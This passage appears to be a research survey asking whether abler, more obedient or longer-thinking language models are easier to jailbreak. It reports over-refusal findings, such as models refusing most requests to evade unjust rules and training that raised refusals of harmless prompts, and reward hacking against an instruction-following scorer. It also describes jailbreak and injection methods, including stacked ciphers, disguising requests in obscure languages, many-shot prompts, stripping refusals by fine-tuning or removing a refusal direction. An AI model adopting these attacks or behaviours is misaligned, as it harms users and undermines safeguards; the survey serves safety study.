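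The tests provide some evidence about the first factor in the formula for a successful jailbreak, whether the model can understand and carry out what the attacker wants, but little about the second, whether a capable model recognizes harm and refuses. The smallest Qwen3 model was safer from some instructions because it couldn't follow them, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer from Base64 requests because it couldn't read them.

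### Strengthening instructions by steering

A more direct experiment would make one model more obedient without changing its size or knowledge. *DIAL* (2026) comes close to this with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The method starts from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word with and without an instruction. It then combines them, with α setting the strength of the instruction:

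new probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with the instruction)^α

At α = 1 this gives the model's normal response to the instruction, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. *DIAL* trains a small added network to imitate the result. The network receives the instruction separately, so the instruction doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

Stronger adherence in this sense needn't make a model less safe, because the formula strengthens whatever response the instruction normally produces, including a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time, but 99% of the time when the prompt also tells it to be malicious. If the model made a single choice between refusing and answering, setting α to 2 would raise the odds of refusal from 99:1 to nearly 1,000,000:1.

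One test in the paper shows the difference between strengthening an instruction and hiding it. The researchers told models to adopt an "evil" persona, asked them 20 questions, and had a panel of three models rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. The table shows these ratings and the IFEval scores for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14B model that was also one of the three judges. The ranges cover four steering strengths.

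| How Phi-4 received the instruction | Evil persona score | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.0 | 10.0% |
| In the prompt | 0.0 | 61.7% |
| Through steering alone, at full strength | 24.4 | 43.3% |
| In the prompt, with steering added | 0.0–0.4 | 63.2–68.2% |

Phi-4 refused to adopt the persona when the prompt asked for it, but partly adopted it when the instruction came only through steering. The steered prompt contained only an ordinary question, so the model had nothing in it to refuse. The added network, which had learned from other personas, apparently conveyed the content of the instruction without triggering the usual refusal.

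The last row bears more directly on whether a more obedient model is less safe. Adding steering to the prompt made Phi-4 better at following IFEval's instructions, and the evil score stayed at or near zero. In this one case, better instruction following did not weaken the refusal.

The evidence is thin, however. The scores measure how evil the answers sounded, not whether Phi-4 would help with a harmful request or resist a jailbreak. Many models also adopt personas without refusing. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all scored above 90 when simply asked to be evil.

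Reducing a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, does not reliably make it refuse more harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) changed models' sycophancy and then tested them on harmful requests. The 2B model refused less often after the change. The paper concludes that researchers should test refusals separately before claiming that changing a trait like sycophancy improves safety.

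### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and researchers have since looked for the cause. The model might lose some of its safety training because fine-tuning doesn't reinforce it, or it might become more obedient because fine-tuning gives it many more examples of doing what a user asks. Only the second explanation would support the view that instruction following itself makes models easier to jailbreak.

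Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model much less safe. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on programming problems and found very little change in how they responded to harmful requests. In this case, neither forgetting nor extra practice at following instructions had much effect on those responses.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) gave several models the same harmless training on school mathematics problems. Attack success rose substantially in some models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning, but only marginally in those that had also learned it during pretraining. This fits forgetting of safety training better than increased obedience, because the models received the same new training but differed in how early they had learned safety. It doesn't rule out increased obedience, since a model that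 learned safety earlier might also be better at resisting pressure to comply.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found more direct signs of a change in compliance. It compared a 7B model that had learned to reason from mathematics problems with the Qwen model it was built from. The researchers used patterns of internal activity to measure separately how inclined each model was to comply and how harmful it perceived a request to be. On harmful requests, the compliance score was strongly negative for the original model and strongly positive for the reasoning model.

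The reasoning model sometimes recognized the harm at first and then generated reasons to comply. As it did so, its measure of harmfulness fell and its compliance score rose. It could still recognize some harm, so forgetting alone is a poor explanation. But its training targeted mathematical reasoning rather than instruction following, and Fu and colleagues found that such training often makes models worse at following instructions. Compliance with harmful requests can evidently rise without a general improvement in instruction following.

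### Unlearning refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*, arguing that fine-tuning is dangerous when it teaches a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, even if those requests are harmless. Ordinary harmless data seldom does this, because the model would have answered such requests anyway. In their tests, earlier collections of harmless data weakened safety only modestly, and some contained examples that moderation tools flagged.

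Researchers altered harmless requests so that a model often refused them, then trained the model to give the original helpful answers. One comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of the data. Before training, the model refused 91% of the requests in the first version and 94% in the second. Both versions had the same answers, and the model trained for the same number of steps on each. It failed to refuse 69% of a separate set of harmful requests after training on the first version, but only 5% after training on the second.

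The second version had a superficial pattern that let the model learn a narrow exception to its usual refusals. Without one, the first version seems to have taught the model to refuse less in general. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if it was useless. But these problems are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference.

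Neither forgetting nor obedience easily explains this result. The model had the same amount of new training in both conditions, so it had similar opportunities to forget, and it had the same practice at giving helpful answers. The conditions differed in whether the model could fit the new answers without changing its general tendency to refuse.

The finding is relevant to ordinary development because developers often train models to stop refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. If that training also makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the model could become both more helpful and easier to jailbreak. An observer might then blame better instruction following, when the actual cause was the loss of refusals.

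### Raising instruction following directly

The most direct test would be to train a model to follow instructions more reliably and measure its response to the same jailbreaks before and after. A comparison model would need the same amount of training on something else, to account for any forgetting caused by further training. A third model could also be trained to answer requests it had wrongly refused, to measure the effect that Wang and colleagues describe.

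The first step is routine. Pyatkin and colleagues did it with an 8B model, and *LIFT* (2026) used their training data to raise the IFEval score of Qwen2.5 7B from 71.2% to 76.4%. But the Qwen model then did worse on two broader instruction-following benchmarks. *LIFT* attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task well. An experimenter would therefore have to check that training improved instruction following generally, not just the IFEval score, before drawing conclusions about jailbreaks.

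### Following the developer's rules

Developers also give models instructions, many of them about safety. A model that gets better at following instructions in general should also get better at following a rule against helping with weapons or fraud. In the tests by Alimaskina and colleagues, all six models nearly always obeyed an embedded instruction to refuse.

Stronger instruction following can protect a model from jailbreaks only if the model keeps to the developer's rule when a user tells it to do something else. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the company's own first, followed by those from the application's developer, the user, and tools or documents. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with all the higher-ranking ones.

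Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tested the effect of training a model further on this ranking. They gave GPT-5 Mini simple rules, such as not revealing a password or always including a certain word, while another model wrote messages to try to make it break them. A short program checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed the rule. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful.

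The training nevertheless improved safety. When the model's highest-ranking instructions included a safety policy, its rate of unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's own tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while it stayed about as helpful. Its score on a version of IFEval that tests whether a model keeps to such top-level instructions rose from 0.92 to 0.96. This is good evidence that a model can become both safer and better at following its developer's rules, and that the improvement can extend to harmful requests it wasn't trained on.

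Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the newly trained version, even though they made more attempts against the newly trained one. These attacks targeted the simple rules, so they don't show how well the model would withstand determined attempts to get harmful answers.

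The training did not improve every kind of instruction following. Guo and colleagues measured instruction following by comparing the model with an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT requests, and its win rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66 after the training. A score for how well its answers matched users' preferences also fell. The model had mainly learned which instructions to prioritize, which probably explains the gain in safety better than a general increase in obedience would.

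A model can also appear to follow the rules better by refusing too much, so the researchers included tasks in which the user's request only looked forbidden and refusing counted as a failure. Without those tasks, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. According to Wang and colleagues, training on such tasks could weaken refusals. Here it lowered the safety score only slightly, perhaps because the model was also being trained to enforce rules.

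## Experiments that vary thinking time

Further training can change a model in unintended ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how long the model thinks instead. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can shorten, lengthen or switch off this stage. The model's weights, knowledge and safety training stay the same, but it can make more use of its abilities when it thinks for longer.

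Letting a model think can improve its performance substantially. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a 4B Qwen3 model scores 41.7 on graduate-level science questions without thinking and 55.9 with it. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of coordination between models that have different information, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4% of the time without thinking, 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no limit.

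The comparison is imperfect. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that a token limit changes only the amount of thinking, but an on/off switch or an effort setting can also change the text the system wraps around the prompt. Thinking also improves reasoning in general, not just instruction following.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks while varying how much the models reasoned. They didn't train the models against these attacks.

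Many of the tests had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text inside a marked block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. In another test, the model answered a factual question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

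The attacks included many-shot prompts, an attacking model that tried up to 25 times and learned from its failures, and a method that optimizes the numbers representing the prompt inside the model. In most tests, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, and in many the success rate approached zero. The optimization method remained effective when the attacker had enough room, but longer reasoning helped against it on nearly every task.

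One chain of thought shows how reasoning can defeat a many-shot attack. The model noticed that every example gave 42 as the answer and considered following the pattern. It then worked out that the examples were inside the block it had to ignore, and solved the problem correctly. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learn faster from such examples, so increasing model size and thinking time can have opposite effects on this kind of attack.

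The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of reasoning, succeeded more often with a little more, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. The three-factor formula allows this rise and fall, which here occurred in a single model with fixed weights.

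### Harmful requests and human attackers

Results on harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 prohibited requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst 10% of its responses to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when an attacking model could reword the requests freely, it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning.

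The researchers blame ambiguity rather than a lack of robustness. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, leaving a question that OpenAI's policy might allow the model to answer. The automated judge still compared the answer with the original request, and could count general information as a successful attack. This explanation is reasonable, because more reasoning can't make a model refuse something its rules allow, but an attacker may not care whether a useful answer broke the policy.

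Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of 80 prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
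| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The success rate per attempt fell from about 9% at the lowest reasoning level to about 4% at the highest, so attackers needed about twice as many attempts to succeed. It didn't fall close to zero, as it did in many of the mathematics tests. The small differences between the middle levels could easily be due to chance, since each average is based on only 20 successes.

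Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, at every reasoning level except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because a confusing attack could both lengthen the reasoning and make the model more likely to fail. The researchers also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to think less, a tactic that worked much better against o1-mini than o1-preview.

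### When the reasoning is visible

OpenAI hid the o1 models' reasoning from users and gave few details of how its researchers had lengthened it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tried a simpler method on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a thinking budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens, made the model answer when it reached the limit, and prompted it to keep thinking if it stopped early.

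When the researchers judged only the final answers, more thinking usually helped against attacks that tried to make the model break an explicit rule. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, ignored embedded instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest thinking budget and 75% with the largest. The share of attacks in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. But more thinking made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

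The prompts in the embedded-instruction test told the model not to follow other instructions, so extra thinking gave it more chance to apply that rule. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on what it had learned in safety training. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are also more ambiguous. The test used requests that the models could mostly understand without much thought, so it provides little evidence about coded requests.

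The trend reversed when the researchers checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content. On the embedded-instruction test, the score of R1-Qwen-14B, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew. Across the models, scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Some decline is inevitable with this way of scoring, because adding text can't remove unsafe content the model has already written. Small risks add up over tokens as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risk isn't spread evenly through a chain of thought, but the arithmetic shows why visible reasoning can be a problem even when final answers are getting safer.

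How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the model repeats an embedded instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it, there may be no harm. But a secret leaks as soon as it appears in the reasoning, and a user can copy dangerous steps from there even if the model then refuses.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it thinks. Wu and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking, but about 87% of the time with 8,000. The tools were simulated, so the result may not apply to working agents. Users can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, attackers did so at least ten times each for o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

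### Training models to reason about safety rules

Thinking longer can help a model apply a safety rule only if it has learned the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the company's written rules and how to reason about them. Conventional safety training uses rules to decide which answers to reward, but doesn't show the model the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model the relevant rules with a range of prompts, and collects chains of thought that refer to those rules. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the resulting examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

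OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13 for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified it as an attempted trick, checked it against the policy and refused. The optimists expect this behavior, but one example chosen by OpenAI doesn't show how often o1 responds this way. Handa and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, gave harmful answers to 24% of requests in the same cipher.

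In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in many ways besides thinking time, so these results can't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of learning the rules. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) has the same limitation. It found one attack effective on GPT-4o but largely ineffective on OpenAI's later reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

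Models can also benefit from seeing the rules when they answer. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method that has a reasoning model check its plans against written safety rules near the end of its thinking. The method reduced safety violations and added few tokens.

### Does the model really deliberate?

Newer evidence suggests that thinking often has little effect on whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the model usually refused.

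The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, three of the models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both. None of the models got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues used a model's internal activity at the first token of its thinking to predict whether it would refuse or comply. Their predictor was right in 76% to 88% of cases, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. After the first fifth of a model's thinking, the rest rarely changed the outcome. Some chains of thought appeared to switch between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

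A model that decides early can still be right, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. But it can't judge the content of a coded request until it has decoded it, so thinking may matter more for those requests. The four models are fairly small, and larger ones may deliberate more.

The same paper's results cast doubt on teaching models to reason about safety. STAR-1, one of the methods tested, trains a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. It cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 45.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, it raised harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7% and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8%. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both measures, but its training also included reinforcement learning, and a much larger effort may produce better results than 1,000 examples.

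Thinking can even make a model less safe. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models from the DeepSeek R1 family with their usual amount of thinking, less, more and none. All three changes made the models safer, and removing the thinking helped most. *SafeChain* suggests that unsafe thoughts can lead to unsafe answers, while very long reasoning gives the model a chance to correct those thoughts. If so, a moderate amount of thinking could be less safe than either none or a great deal.

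### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stacked ciphers

The pessimists' best evidence from varying thinking time comes from requests that are hard for a model to decipher. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) encoded harmful requests with one to six successive ciphers and sent them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off. They measured how often the model recovered the original request and how often it gave a harmful answer.

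With one cipher, reasoning seemed to make the model slightly safer, but with two or more, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning than without it. The success rate peaked at two ciphers without reasoning and at three with reasoning, where it exceeded 65%, then declined in both modes. The model also decoded fewer requests in both modes as the researchers added ciphers.

The paper gives exact figures for up to three ciphers, apparently with reasoning on. The last column below divides the success rate by the recovery rate to estimate how often the model gave a harmful answer to a request it had recovered.

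| Ciphers | Requests recovered | Attack success | Success per recovered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | 72% |

The last column combines two factors from the three-factor formula, compliance and usefulness. It rose steeply from one cipher to three while understanding barely changed, so reading the requests was not the difficulty at this stage. Claude decoded two ciphers almost perfectly and still gave a harmful answer about half the time. With more ciphers, understanding became the limit. With six, the model recovered only about half of the requests in a version of the test that chose ciphers at random.

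The formula also shows why the effect of reasoning could change direction. In an invented example, reasoning raises the chance of decoding three ciphers from 50% to 90%, but lowers the chance of a harmful answer to a decoded request from 80% to 70%. The attack's success rises from 40% to 63%, even though the model refuses more of the requests it decodes. With one cipher, the model can already decode nearly everything, so reasoning can't improve decoding much, and any extra refusals make the model safer. Reasoning may also have made the model more willing to answer. Better decoding would explain the later peak too. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the codes that worked best against the strongest Claude models were harder than those that worked best against Claude 3 Haiku.

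This comparison also bears on the theory that codes work by overloading a model. If Claude missed the harm because it had too little computation left for a safety check, extra reasoning should have made attacks succeed less often. They succeeded more often, though better decoding may have hidden any improvement in the check. In another test, the researchers laid out the prompt more clearly, which should have reduced the load. Success rose from 1.6% to 19.8% with one cipher and from 53.6% to 64.2% with two, while recovery hardly changed. That result is hard to explain by overload, but it fits the view that safety training didn't cover such requests well.

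The study's comparison of reasoning on and off covers only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues chose their 125 requests from those that o4-mini had consistently rejected under single ciphers, so the success rate with one cipher is probably lower than it would be for typical requests. The prompts presented the task as help with fiction and explained how to decode the text, so the model had to follow a series of directions but didn't have to identify the ciphers itself. People checked every answer that the automated judge marked as unsafe, which makes the success rates more reliable than those in many similar studies.

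### Newer reasoning models

Stacked ciphers still worked in 2026 on models without extra protection. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports that they succeeded 100% of the time in tests of reasoning models, and at most 15% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini with the paper's defence added. The paper doesn't compare the same model at different amounts of thinking.

More reasoning effort hasn't reliably protected newer models from attacks that target the reasoning itself. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found this for gpt-oss, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found it for GPT-5 mini. More effort may have little room to improve responses to plain harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.76% of them across standard and extended thinking modes combined.

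The recent figures for Anthropic's models with thinking on and off mostly concern embedded instructions. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates for attacks on models that operate a computer. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% with standard thinking, while the rates for Mythos Preview were 0.43% and 0.39%. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts with thinking on and no safeguards. Safeguards made a far larger difference than thinking did, and with them the rate was 0.5% with thinking and zero without.

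*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen-Flash. Turning thinking on made embedded instructions succeed more often in nearly every setting. Other Qwen models became safer with more thinking in tests by Wu and colleagues, but the prompts in those tests explicitly warned the models about embedded instructions.

### What decides the direction of the effect

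Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely to an attack. The model must be able to separate instructions from other text in its prompt. Someone must have written rules that cover the case. The model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to an unfamiliar input. They say their experiments show that thinking time helps a model apply the rules, but don't address the other three requirements.

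Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in the prompts and in the models' safety training. When a prompt states exactly what to ignore, more thinking gives the model more chance to obey. More thinking can't settle a case that the rules leave open, and a model with weak safety training may use the time to find a way to help with a harmful request.

Thinking also seems to help least where safety training is missing, which fits mismatched generalization. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and proposed that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. A little training on attacked inputs can therefore make later thinking more effective. o1 may have gained so much from longer reasoning, without special training against the attacks, because its earlier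 training had already made it fairly robust.

For coded requests, the effect of thinking also depends on whether the model could read the request without it. If it could, thinking can make the model safer by improving its judgement; otherwise, thinking removes the protection that came from not understanding the request. Thinking may also make any harmful answer more useful.

So no single amount of thinking is likely to be safest against every attack. *Exstill* notes that current OpenAI and Claude models let users set the level of effort, from none or low up to a maximum. An attacker who controls this setting can choose low effort for an attack the model would recognize if it thought carefully, and high effort for a request the model must think carefully to decode.

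## Whether abler models recognise harm better

A model that can read a coded request, whether at once or only after long thought, still has to recognise the harm and then refuse. The optimistic view therefore holds only if greater ability improves recognition and recognition leads to refusal. Researchers can test these conditions separately by asking a model to judge whether a request is harmful without answering it.

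### Models as judges of harm

More capable models are better at judging whether an answer is harmful. Panfilov and colleagues had each attacking model also score the target model's replies, then compared those scores with the labels of a separate HarmBench judge, which agrees well with people. The correlation was higher for models that did better on MMLU-Pro.

This supports the first step but casts some doubt on the second. Panfilov and colleagues had removed the attacking models' refusals by fine-tuning them on nearly 1,500 harmful examples. The abler ones could still tell which replies were harmful, so a model can lose its refusals and still recognise harm. The judges' task was also easier, since they graded a finished reply on a set scale, while a model under attack has to notice the harm in a request before it answers.

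Larger judges may do better partly because they are better at following instructions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models of up to 32 billion parameters struggled to keep to the required output format as the judging task became more complex.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked six general-purpose models to label requests, rather than replies, as harmful or benign. GPT-4 flagged 86.8% of the plain harmful requests and 86.6% of those disguised with codes, fiction or rewording, but only 1.5% of the benign ones. All six models scored better overall than the five dedicated filters tested.

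The study is less useful for ranking the six models by ability. GPT-4 had an advantage because the researchers had used it to label the requests. The paper's figures also conflict. One table shows that Mistral Large detected 64.4% of plain harmful requests, but its rates by category in another table average about 86%.

Models may also differ from researchers in what they classify as harmful. All six models flagged every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but none flagged more than 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. Because they flagged the threat requests so reliably, they probably interpreted the advice requests correctly too, but classified most of them as harmless.

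Sometimes a request is harmful only because of the user's purpose. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that when two users word a request identically, the text can't show that their purposes differ. In its user study, 13.7% of responses favoured refusing such a request when it related to fraud, compared with 66.3% for one related to bomb-making. Even a more capable model can't identify a purpose that the prompt doesn't reveal, although earlier messages might reveal it.

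### Recognition under disguise

In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by disguising 105 harmful requests in several ways and sending them to six models. One disguise was Toki Pona, an invented language with a deliberately tiny vocabulary. They counted a request as understood if the reply identified the task and treated it as the one to answer, whether the model then helped or refused. In the table, the first figure is the share of requests understood and the second is the share that drew harmful help.

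| Model | Yoruba | Toki Pona | Caesar cipher | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% / 12.4% | 15.2% / 2.9% | 96.2% / 2.9% | 94.3% / 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% / 41.9% | 54.3% / 40.0% | No usable replies | 58.1% / 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3% / 10.5% | 33.3% / 13.3% | No usable replies | 41.0% / 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.1% / 21.0% | 72.4% / 56.2% | 100.0% / 1.9% | 88.6% / 49.5% |
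| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4% / 47.6% | 24.8% / 9.5% | 68.6% / 6.7% | 87.6% / 56.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 81.0% / 52.4% | 41.0% / 28.6% | 99.0% / 0.0% | 96.2% / 24.8% |

GPT-4o gave harmful help as rarely in Toki Pona as in the Caesar cipher, but it understood about six times as many requests in the cipher, so only the cipher result is good evidence of safety. In formal logic, GPT-4o understood nearly as many requests as in the cipher and gave harmful help with more than half of them. Poor understanding can't explain that difference, but the model may still have failed to recognise the harm, because it can work out what a request asks for without judging it harmful.

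Results from two Claude models give some support to the view that abler models recognise harm better. Opus 4.5, the more capable of the two, understood slightly more of the Yoruba requests than Sonnet 4.5 and gave harmful help a quarter as often. The pattern was similar in Zulu. However, Anthropic may have trained the two models differently. About half of their replies in formal logic were also blocked or empty, so those results are hard to compare with the others.

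Jiang and colleagues also varied how easy the Toki Pona requests were to understand by turning them into three English versions, each more explicit than the last, while keeping the content as constant as they could. The share of requests understood rose by 15 to 41 percentage points from the vaguest version to the clearest, depending on the model, but the rate of harmful help showed no common trend across models. Better understanding evidently doesn't push compliance in one direction, although a clearer request may also sound more harmful.

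*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found that encodings and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, cut harmful compliance almost to zero in five open models, while comprehension failures rose sharply. More refusals don't always mean better recognition of harm either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced characters with near-identical ones, Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore didn't come from recognising harm.

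### From recognition to refusal

The second step of the optimistic argument often fails. Mariaccia and colleagues compared how models labelled requests with how they responded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered requests it had labelled harmful up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so more than half the time. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but in these cases labelling a request harmful didn't lead the models to refuse it.

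*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar gap in assistants that process images as well as text. They refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. If those rates stayed the same, a model that understood every request would still answer about half of them.

The gap between recognising a harm and refusing to help depends heavily on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted how often open models identified a harm and gave guidance anyway. They did so in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. The models can therefore act on what they recognise, at least on subjects where developers have presumably trained them to. A model might also label a surveillance system wrong but not treat that as a reason to refuse to help design one, since governments and employers use such systems legally.

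Models also refuse when their own reasoning favours helping. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed for a justified exception. They refused 75.4% of the requests. In most cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule, but they still declined to help.

There is less evidence on how the link between recognition and refusal changes with model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger models in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 series were generally more aware of risks, but beyond a certain size, some were more likely to treat harmful or ambiguous requests as having a legitimate purpose. Models that were better at inferring the user's intent also tended to give safer answers.

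### Looking inside a model

These tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

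Many interventions use a direction, a pattern of activation that corresponds to some property. A common way to find one is to subtract two averages:

harmfulness direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Adding this direction to a model's activations strengthens the property, and taking it out weakens the property.

In every chat model they tested, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests they had nearly always refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering along them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 research that found families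 of directions that can control refusal.

A direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily represent harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the instruction. Harmful instructions produced similar activations at the end of the instruction whether or not the model refused them, but activations at the end of the prompt depended on whether the model would refuse.

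Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless instruction, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to distinguish the two. They added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the prompt was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

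The second result is less conclusive than the first. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" is an answer in this test, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out words associated with refusing. If it only makes "No" more likely, the test can't show that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. This problem doesn't affect the finding that harmful instructions look alike whether or not the model refuses them.

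The two signals may also develop at different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared versions of the 7B model OLMo-3 saved during training. The directions representing moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest forerunner in the pretrained model, so later training largely created it.

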